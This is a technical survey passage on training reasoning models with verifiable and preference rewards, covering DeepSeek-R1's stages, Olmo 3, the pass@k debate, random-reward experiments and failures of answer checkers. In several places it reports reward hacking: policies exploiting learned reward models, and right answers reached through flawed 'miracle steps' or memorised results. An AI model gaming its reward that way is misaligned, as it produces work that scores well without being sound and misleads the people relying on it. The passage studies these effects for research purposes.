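
### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning

Guo and colleagues did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. In reward hacking, the model finds responses that score highly without being good. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of compute and complicated training.

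The most important difference between a checking program and a learned reward may be how well each holds up over long training. Wilson et al. and Tu et al. found that a good reward model can do nearly as well as a checking program over a single update or a single round of DPO. But over thousands of updates, a model has many chances to learn outputs that the reward model overrates, as seems to have happened in Ivison et al.'s extended PPO run.

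Guo and colleagues document reward hacking with a reward model for helpfulness, so their result does not establish how long a reward model trained specifically on mathematical correctness would have lasted before the policy began to exploit it.

### How DeepSeek-R1 brought preferences back

R1-Zero was a poor assistant. Its responses were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.7 per cent. To build DeepSeek-R1, the developers started again from the same pretrained model and trained it in four stages.

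1. SFT on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. DeepSeek made these largely by selecting correct R1-Zero responses and having people and another model rewrite them.
2. Reinforcement learning with checked answers, plus a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples, of which 600,000 were reasoning problems with correct responses from the stage 2 model, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions.
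4. Reinforcement learning with checked answers for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH500 (%) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IFEval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
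| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Codeforces is a site for programming competitions, and its ratings work like those in chess.

The results of stage 2 were nearly the reverse of those in the self-rewarding experiment. AIME accuracy rose by 15 points, while one chat score rose by 5.7 and the other fell by 3.8. In stage 4, chat improved greatly, but AIME accuracy rose by only 1.7 points. Each kind of reward mainly improved what it measured. Stage 4 is weaker evidence for this because it used both kinds of reward, and mathematics had less room to improve after the earlier training.

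DeepSeek took several precautions with the helpfulness reward. It trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning questions, balanced the lengths of the better and worse responses, and kept only pairs where four comparisons by DeepSeek-V3 clearly favoured one response. The reward model scored only the final answer, to minimise interference with the reasoning before it. DeepSeek still used preference rewards only for the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use risked reward hacking.

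### Olmo 3

DeepSeek published R1's scores by stage but not its training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a later family of 7B and 32B models from the Allen Institute for AI, which also released the training data and intermediate models. The Think models in this family write a long reasoning trace before they answer. They went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, then DPO on up to 200,000 pairs, then a modified form of GRPO. The team published results for the 32B model after 750 and 2,300 reinforcement learning updates.

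| Olmo 3 Think 32B | SFT | DPO | 750 updates | 2,300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 (%) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles (%) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (%) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench, unfamiliar constraints (%) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
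| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO again improved reasoning considerably, raising the AIME 2025 score by 4.5 points, more than the first 750 updates of reinforcement learning did. However, this was not iterative preference optimisation. For every prompt, the chosen response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, so no judge had to rank the two responses.

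The improvement depended on the rejected responses. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a development version of the 7B model on the chosen responses alone, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Using DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses instead raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9. The model had apparently learned what it could from imitating responses like the chosen ones, but still benefited from contrasting them with worse ones.

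A separate comparison on the 7B model shows the effect of each stage alone. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

| Olmo 3 Think 7B | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | IFEval (%) | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 | 71.9 |
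| All three | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 | 74.1 |

DPO and reinforcement learning did about equally well on competition mathematics. DPO did better on programming, and reinforcement learning did much better at following precise instructions, where DPO had made the model slightly worse.

The reinforcement learning stage was not purely RLVR either, because about a fifth of its 104,869 prompts were general chat, with responses scored by an LLM judge. The team had found that training only on verifiable constraints raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, and that mixing in other kinds of prompts largely prevented the drop in a 7B model. In the longer 32B run, AlpacaEval still fell back to its pre-DPO level.

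The largest gain came from Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, which answers without a reasoning trace. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 8.2 per cent after SFT to 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, reports that both the Instruct and Think models went through SFT on long reasoning, and that the Instruct model was then trained to answer directly. The Think model scored 66.2 per cent after its SFT, so reinforcement learning may partly have recovered an ability that the Instruct model's later training had suppressed.

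### How gains grow with compute

Tripling the number of updates in Olmo 3's extended run raised its AIME 2025 score by 5.6 points, or about 3.5 points per doubling, and its IFBench score by 20.5 points. Its MATH score, already at 96 per cent, hardly changed, and neither did its programming scores. Ettinger and colleagues stopped the run because they ran out of compute, before performance had fully levelled off.

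Researchers have tried to describe such curves with general formulas. Under a log-linear law, each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, while a log-sigmoid law gives an S-shaped curve that flattens near a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that both laws closely approximate the course of training over a limited range of compute. The proof covers a simplified case with a single training prompt, in which the model can no longer improve at carrying out each strategy and further training only makes the valid strategies more probable.

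If both laws fit equally well, a good fit is weak evidence about where the gains will end. A straight line through Olmo 3's two AIME 2025 scores would rise past 100 per cent, the maximum possible score, after about 180,000 updates. An S-shaped curve through the same two scores could level off at 80 per cent or at 95 per cent.

Shorter-range forecasts may still be useful. *CoScale-RL* (2026) cites a finding by Khatri and colleagues (2025) that the early part of a reward curve can predict a run's final accuracy. A developer could use this to stop an unpromising run early.

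How much reinforcement learning improves a model also depends on the compute used in pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varies the compute used in both stages and derives a law for how pretraining compute changes the learning curve during reinforcement learning. It also cites earlier work in which the gains from post-training levelled off as both kinds of compute increased. A curve measured on one base model therefore can't be assumed to apply to another.

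### What changed besides the reward

R1-Zero and the iterative preference experiments differ in much more than their rewards. For example, the amount of sampling differs by a factor of more than a hundred.

| | Responses sampled in training | Responses per prompt | Maximum response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding Llama 2 70B, two rounds | at least 44,000 | 4 | – |
| Pang and colleagues on GSM8K, four rounds | about 900,000 | 30 | – |
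| Tülu 3 8B, RLVR stage | about 100,000 | about 3, over separate passes | 2,048 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 5.3 million | 16 | 65,536 |

The totals are calculated from the published settings. They don't differ consistently between preference training and RLVR, since Pang and colleagues sampled about nine times as many responses for preference training as Tülu 3 did for its RLVR stage. Their model also gained 26 points on GSM8K, compared with 3.3 for Tülu 3, although it started from a much lower score.

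Sampling more responses per prompt makes hard problems usable for training. If a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, four attempts will all fail 81 per cent of the time, but 16 attempts will all fail only 44 per cent of the time. With 16 attempts per problem, R1-Zero could therefore learn from problems where the self-rewarding procedure, with four, would usually have had no correct response to choose, even with a perfect judge.

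Response length probably matters more. Olmo 3's Think models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per response during reinforcement learning, several times Tülu 3's maximum. The self-rewarding model's answers also grew longer, but its judge may have rewarded length regardless of quality. When the reward depends on a verified answer, longer reasoning increases it only if the model reaches the correct answer more often.

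Generating long responses takes a lot of compute, however. For their 32B model, Ettinger and colleagues used about five times as much compute for generating responses as for training, and for their 7B model about 14 times as much.

Guo and colleagues think PPO may discourage long reasoning because it usually applies the KL penalty at every token as part of the reward, so a longer response can accumulate a larger penalty. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead. With a common default setting, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on the MATH task, but it came close after tuning, so GRPO itself was probably not the main source of R1-Zero's gains.

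Developers of RLVR models also choose prompts by difficulty, which Yuan and colleagues did not do. For the 7B Think model, Ettinger and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt before reinforcement learning and removed prompts with six or more correct responses (a success rate above 62.5 per cent). During training they kept sampling until each batch was full of prompts with both correct and incorrect responses, much as the *DAPO* developers did. *CoScale-RL* proposes collecting more worked solutions for SFT when the model can't solve a problem at all. Once the model solves it sometimes, the problem moves to reinforcement learning, with more attempts per prompt until the model solves it reliably.

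## Whether verifiable rewards teach new reasoning or bring out what the model has

DeepSeek-R1-Zero came to solve most AIME problems without supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning either gave it new ways to reason or made it far better at using ones it had picked up in pretraining. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the base model can already produce the correct reasoning of a model trained with verifiable rewards, and that training only makes it more frequent. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that this conclusion rests on a measure that counts answers that are right by luck, and that a stricter measure shows an improvement in reasoning.

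### Use and reach

Both sides compare models by pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of $k$ samples. If each sample solves a problem with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p = 0.02$ on each sample. The chance that 100 independent samples include at least one correct solution is $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$. If training raises $p$ to 0.6, a single answer is thirty times as likely to be correct. But the original model could usually solve the problem too, given 100 samples, so training may have made the model much more reliable while adding very little to the range of problems it can solve.

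The weaker model can even score higher when both models get many attempts at each problem. Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving any problem in a test on each attempt, while the trained model always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model leads by 60 to 2 on pass@1. The base model overtakes it at 46 samples per problem and leads by 87 to 60 at 100.

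In practice, researchers draw $n$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random $k$ of them would include a success:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For the clips problem, with three correct attempts out of eight, this gives 0.38 for pass@1, 0.64 for pass@2 and 0.93 for pass@4.

The usual training objective gives some reason to expect verifiable rewards to bring out existing reasoning more than they teach new reasoning. With a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, and a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model's odds of a correct solution are about 22,000 times the starting model's. This raises a success rate of 2 per cent to 99.8 per cent, but a rate of one in a billion only to about 0.002 per cent. However, the calculation treats each problem separately, while in real training, learning on one problem carries over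 to others. Many RLVR runs also drop the KL penalty.

### The base model catches up

Yue and colleagues compared pretrained models with the same models after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on benchmarks such as MATH500 and Minerva Math, and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC23.

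The trained models scored higher when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva Math, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed a similar pattern.

In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

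| GRPO updates | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | Test problems, pass@1 (%) | Test problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 updates more than doubled pass@1 and hardly changed pass@256. The next 300 updates raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems, where pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. Some of the drop in pass@256 may therefore come from training too long on a small set of problems.

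The loss also doesn't occur with every algorithm. Yue and colleagues tried five other reinforcement learning algorithms, and three of them ended with a pass@256 of 69.2 to 69.7 on the test problems, level with the base model or just above it. These three results are better described as no gain in reach than as a loss of reach.

The base and trained models solved mostly the same problems. Given many samples per problem, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its RLVR-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a subset of LiveCodeBench, the trained model solved one problem that its starting model missed, and missed four that its starting model solved. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

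Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues suggest that RLVR explores too little because the model trains only on its own samples, and samples far from its usual output are mostly nonsense and get no reward. They limit their claim to current methods and leave open whether much larger runs would do better.

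### Lucky answers

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A blind guess is right one time in a thousand, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer 64 per cent of the time. At large $k$, a model can therefore get credit under pass@k for problems it cannot solve.

Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand to check for guessing. Among the GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a filtered set of hard AIME problems, the base model had one for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. The samples are tiny, but they rule out guessing as the whole explanation. The programming results do too, because a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

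Wen and colleagues made the check systematic with a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. An 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each solution several times, and they reported results for accepting a solution if any, most or all of the verdicts were favourable.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its *DAPO*-trained version, using up to 1,024 samples. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure at every $k$ on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The benefit was much less clear on MATH500 and AMC23. Minerva Math showed no improvement, perhaps because it includes physics and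 free-form answers, while the training problems all had integer answers.

This is a serious objection to the AIME results in particular, but it depends on a single pair of models and a small judge model. The judge might favour the fuller explanations of a model trained to reason at length, although Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its verdicts by hand.

Wen and colleagues add a proof that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though the program checks only answers. Let $p_c$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability $a$, and unsound reasoning with probability $b$. For large groups, the expected advantages are

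$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p_c)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p_c\,(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p_c = 0.2$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, sound responses get +1.46 on average and unsound ones −0.36. As long as $a$ exceeds $b$, sound reasoning becomes more common.

However, Yue and colleagues could accept all of this. If $p_c$ is zero, there is no sound reasoning to reinforce, so the proof shows only that RLVR selects sound reasoning the model can already produce. In Wen and colleagues' own training run, the stricter score on AIME 2024 rose notably within the first 20 rounds of sampling. A gain that early looks more like selection than the discovery of new methods.

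### Longer training and a little outside help

Yue and colleagues' controlled runs lasted at most 450 updates, while R1-Zero's lasted 10,400. Wen and colleagues cite two studies with more favourable results. *ProRL*, a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, reports new reasoning patterns after training, but also a loss of pass@k. It attributes the earlier negative results to runs that covered a single subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. *AceReason-Nemotron* reports statistically significant gains in pass@k up to 1,024 samples, with a persistent lead on LiveCodeBench, where guessing is unlikely to help. If these results hold up, RLVR can extend the range of problems a model can solve under some conditions, but the 450-update run suggests that extra training on a narrow set of problems does not.

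In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that training doesn't expand the range of problems a model can solve because the hardest ones give no training signal when every sample fails. This is probably too strong, because Wilson and colleagues' measurements showed that a model can get better at a problem by training on others.

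Cai and colleagues added a small amount of teaching to RLVR. They had the model attempt each training problem 256 times to find those it rarely or never solved. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems, ran GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points. With ordinary RLVR, it fell by 0.5 points.

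The second figure closely matches Yue and colleagues' finding. The first shows that a little outside material can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but a teacher wrote that material, so the result is as much about distillation as about reinforcement learning. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiment, GRPO enabled small models to solve harder artificial problems than they could before, which is better evidence that reinforcement learning alone can extend that range.

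### Gains from random rewards

If RLVR mostly brings out existing abilities, a poor reward might work nearly as well as a good one. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4 per cent on MATH500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's majority answer before training | +27.1 |
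| A popular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B by coin toss brought almost three quarters of the gain that rewarding correct answers did, even though a coin toss carries no information about mathematics. Such rewards did little for Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and sometimes made them worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, and the other rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

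Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to a behaviour they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for those without. Training with any of the rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90 per cent or higher, though with correct rewards it later fell again. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points.

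That doesn't explain why random rewards would cause the change. They raise a response's probability as often as they lower it, so on average the effects should cancel. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the imbalance to GRPO's clipping, which sets a limit at 1.2 times a token's old probability. A rare token soon reaches that limit, but a token that starts at 90 per cent never can, because its limit would be 108 per cent. Common tokens can therefore keep rising after rare ones have stopped, and the model increasingly favours what it already does most. When the team removed clipping, random rewards no longer helped reliably, though some runs improved by chance.

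Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes the model more confident, but they found that confidence alone does not improve the model. They think strong models benefit from random rewards because these models produce fewer wrong answers for the rewards to reinforce.

Contamination may also explain why meaningless rewards raise scores. Wu and colleagues showed that Qwen models could complete MATH500 problems from memory, and that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the worst affected. Given the first 60 per cent of a problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, and it correctly answered 53.6 per cent of these unfinished problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Formatting may explain part of the gain too. The model does badly in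 the standard chat format, and Wu and colleagues note that much of the apparent improvement only restores the score it gets without that format.

They then generated long arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers soon made it worse. They conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH500.

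In a later study, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also used newly generated arithmetic problems, but they did get gains from random rewards, which memorised answers can't explain. They trained versions of OLMo 2 7B saved at successive points in its pretraining and mid-training. Early versions learned almost nothing even from correct rewards. Versions from later in pretraining learned only from correct rewards. With versions from mid-training, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

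In one experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a late-pretraining version and an early mid-training version on identical responses with identical random rewards, 16 times. The best run took the mid-training version from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent, but the average gain in that set of runs was 4.5 points, so the best run overstates the effect. Picking out that run also requires knowing the right answers, which random rewards don't provide. The comparison between versions is more reliable. The mid-training version gained more on average whichever model had written the responses, so the difference came from the model being trained, not the data.

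Mao and colleagues also found two versions of OLMo that both scored 3.5 per cent before training. After training with correct rewards, the best run from one version reached 8.5 per cent and the best run from the other reached 55 per cent. Models with the same low score before training can therefore differ greatly in usable ability.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, considers the cause of these gains unsettled because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Whatever the cause, a gain on MATH500 by a Qwen2.5-Math model is weak evidence of new reasoning, because rewards assigned at random can produce most of it. Gains on fresh problems that appear only with correct rewards are much better evidence that the reward taught the model something.

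### Habits that make training work

Before training with verifiable rewards, a base model may need a way of working through problems more than a stock of solutions. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama about 30.

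Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, backtracking from a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training, and its scores rose as it checked and backtracked more.

Comparing two models can't establish that the habits caused the difference, so the team fine-tuned Llama on examples of the habits written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with the right habits but wrong final answers worked equally well, while training on empty reasoning of the same length left Llama at 30 to 35 per cent. Further pretraining on mathematical web pages chosen for these habits also brought Llama up to Qwen's level.

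Reinforcement learning did depend on something already in the model, as Yue and colleagues argue, but that something was a method of search. A model that checks and backtracks more persistently may reach solutions it would almost never have written in one straight attempt, so it is hard here to separate bringing out an old ability from building a new one.

Evidence from inside the models leans towards the view that verifiable rewards bring out reasoning the model already has. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) traced which attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) mattered for competition problems. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation activated many new heads, and most of those added by fine-tuning stayed active. During GRPO, heads became active and many later became inactive again, leaving a small set. However, disabling such heads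 is a noisy test. In one distilled 7B model, turning off the supposed reasoning heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. A small internal change could also greatly affect what a model can solve.

### The same pattern under preference tuning

The same doubt arose about preference tuning before most of the work on RLVR. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for up to five rounds on the models' own answers, labelled by whether they matched the known answers. They used SFT on correct answers, DPO on pairs, or alternated between the two. All three methods raised pass@1. DPO, for example, raised Mistral's score on GSM8K by 9.2 points over the first-round model, which had been trained with ordinary SFT.

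For Mistral, they then collected the problems that a later model solved and the first-round model had missed. The first-round model solved nearly all of them when given up to 64 attempts. Repeated training had mostly taught the model to get right on the first attempt what it could already solve within 64, much as in Yue and colleagues' experiments with RLVR.

Wu, Li and Liu also found that other abilities declined as pass@1 rose, which they call self-improvement reversal. Answers became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used. On the algebra problems in MATH, repeated SFT lowered the accuracy of models trained on GSM8K. Repeated DPO raised it, but the gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened. They read this as progress on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, which goes a little too far. Their measure divides the gap by the score on easy problems, so it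 can rise even when accuracy on hard problems improves, for example if easy problems went from 50 to 60 per cent and hard ones from 10 to 11.

The same pattern appears with SFT, DPO and GRPO, so it probably comes from training a model on a selection of its own answers rather than from anything specific to verifiable rewards.

### An experiment that could decide it

*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) still described the question as debated in late 2026. A large part of the difficulty is showing that the base model can't solve a problem. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). After 1,024 failed attempts without a success, it could still be 0.3 per cent. Ruling out a success rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000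 attempts, all of them failures.

A decisive experiment would use a model with public pretraining data and new problems whose answers a program can check in full, such as writing formal proofs or programs that must pass hidden tests. This would rule out memorised and lucky answers. The researchers would set aside problems that the base model failed 300,000 times, then train it by RLVR on other problems, with no solutions from a stronger model.

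The experiment would need two comparison runs from the same base model with the same compute, one with random rewards and one with SFT on the base model's own correct solutions. If only the RLVR model then solved a good share of the reserved problems within a few hundred samples, verifiable rewards would have extended the range of problems the model can solve. If none of the three models did, Yue and colleagues' claim would hold for training of that length, and the next step would be a longer run on more varied problems.

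With 100 reserved problems, the base model would have to generate 30 million samples, nearly six times as many as R1-Zero generated in its whole training. That much sampling is feasible for a small model writing short proofs.

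## Where automatic answer checking fails

A verifiable reward depends on what the program compares, which in mathematics is usually the final answer. Suppose a model answers the clips problem by writing that half of 48 is 26 and that 48 + 26 = 72. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel and the solution receives full reward. A sound solution that ends in "seventy-two" instead of "72" may receive none. If the task is to prove a theorem, there is no short answer to compare.

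### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Fudan University and Ant Group, mathematics graduate students assessed solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained on outcome rewards. The 146 problems came from two olympiads and OpenMathReasoning, a public training dataset. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the ones before it.

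| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

Only half of the correct answers came with sound reasoning. (The paper's text gives 57.7 per cent as the share of flawed OpenMathReasoning solutions, but its table gives the same figure as the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.) Across the whole dataset, which also includes proofs, the main faults were logical fallacies and guesses, such as assuming that a pattern seen in a few cases always holds.

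That is a poor proof but a sensible tactic when only the answer counts. The audit also has no comparison with the same models before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that outcome rewards made their reasoning worse. Wen and colleagues' proof implies that outcome rewards improve reasoning, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does.

The size of that difference matters, and memorised answers can shrink it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on about 9,000 problems, rewarding only right answers. They classified 131 flaws in solutions that had reached the right answer. The most common flaw, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. Another 21 were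 "miracle steps", where the correct expression appears after a derivation that doesn't lead to it.

To see where these answers came from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and checked its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83 per cent of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63 per cent of those whose solutions had other flaws. This suggests that the model had memorised some answers in pretraining, although the evidence is only a correlation.

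In the earlier example using Wen and colleagues' formula, unsound responses reached the right answer 10 per cent of the time, and sound ones got an average advantage of +1.46. If recalled answers raise the unsound responses' success rate to 80 per cent, that advantage drops to +0.21, so training still favours sound reasoning, but much more weakly.

Stronger models also reached right answers through bad reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that their own model had only ever solved that way. On these, the reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

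### Scoring the reasoning against a rubric

Mang and colleagues then replaced the answer reward with a learned reward model that scores the whole solution from 0 to 10. The reward model uses a rubric that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each problem. A rubric might require checking that a divisor is not zero, for example. The other training settings stayed the same.

They tested the result with a strict form of pass@k, similar to Wen and colleagues', in which Gemini judged the reasoning. With 1,024 samples per problem on AIME 2024, the score was 26.7 per cent after training on answers and 62.6 per cent after training on rubrics. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Slips that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions were longer.

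In this experiment, Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the reward model, and judged the outcome. Human annotators mostly agreed with its verdicts and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. But Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may come as much from Gemini's ability as from the rubrics. Also, 17.6 per cent of the solutions to which the reward model gave its top score were unsound.

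Spotting bad reasoning automatically is harder than the published scores suggest. *Right Is Not Enough* reports F1 scores, which penalise both missed flaws and false alarms. On the 146 problems in the paper's table, a judge that called every solution flawed would score 75 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 75.9 per cent when it judged whole solutions, and 83.4 per cent when it checked each step against a list of error types.

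### Correct answers marked wrong

Suppose the reference answer is $x > 2$ and the model writes $(2, \infty)$. The two mean the same thing, but a program that compares text will reject the model's answer. A program that parses formulas may also reject it if it has no rule for turning intervals into inequalities.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an automatic checker rejects correct answers. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered each of about 250,000 problems four times, and Prime Verifier, a widely used program, checked the answers. It rejected about 226,000 that were in the required format. Two language models re-examined these and agreed that 87,000, or 38.5 per cent, were correct. A manual check of 200 of those 87,000 found one mistake. The most common causes of wrong rejections were words in the answer and differences in formatting or notation. The 38.5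 per cent is a share of the rejected answers, so the error rate over all answers was lower.

During GRPO, wrongly rejecting a correct answer can train the model to produce it less often. If three of eight attempts are right and the checker rejects one of them, the group's mean reward falls to 0.25 and the rejected answer gets an advantage of −0.58 (−0.25 before scaling). If the checker rejects all three, the group gives no training signal. *TinyV* reports that, early in training Qwen2.5 models on hard problems, the checker found no right answer for about half of the prompts. The figure was 35 per cent when language models judged the answers.

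The team's remedy is a small language model that rechecks only the answers the program rejects. Rechecking them adds about 6 per cent to training time. The table compares the two checkers on the same 5,000 training problems. HardVerify-Math is the team's own benchmark of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check.

| Model and checker | HardVerify-Math (%) | MATH500 (%) | AMC (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
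|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, program only | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, program only | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
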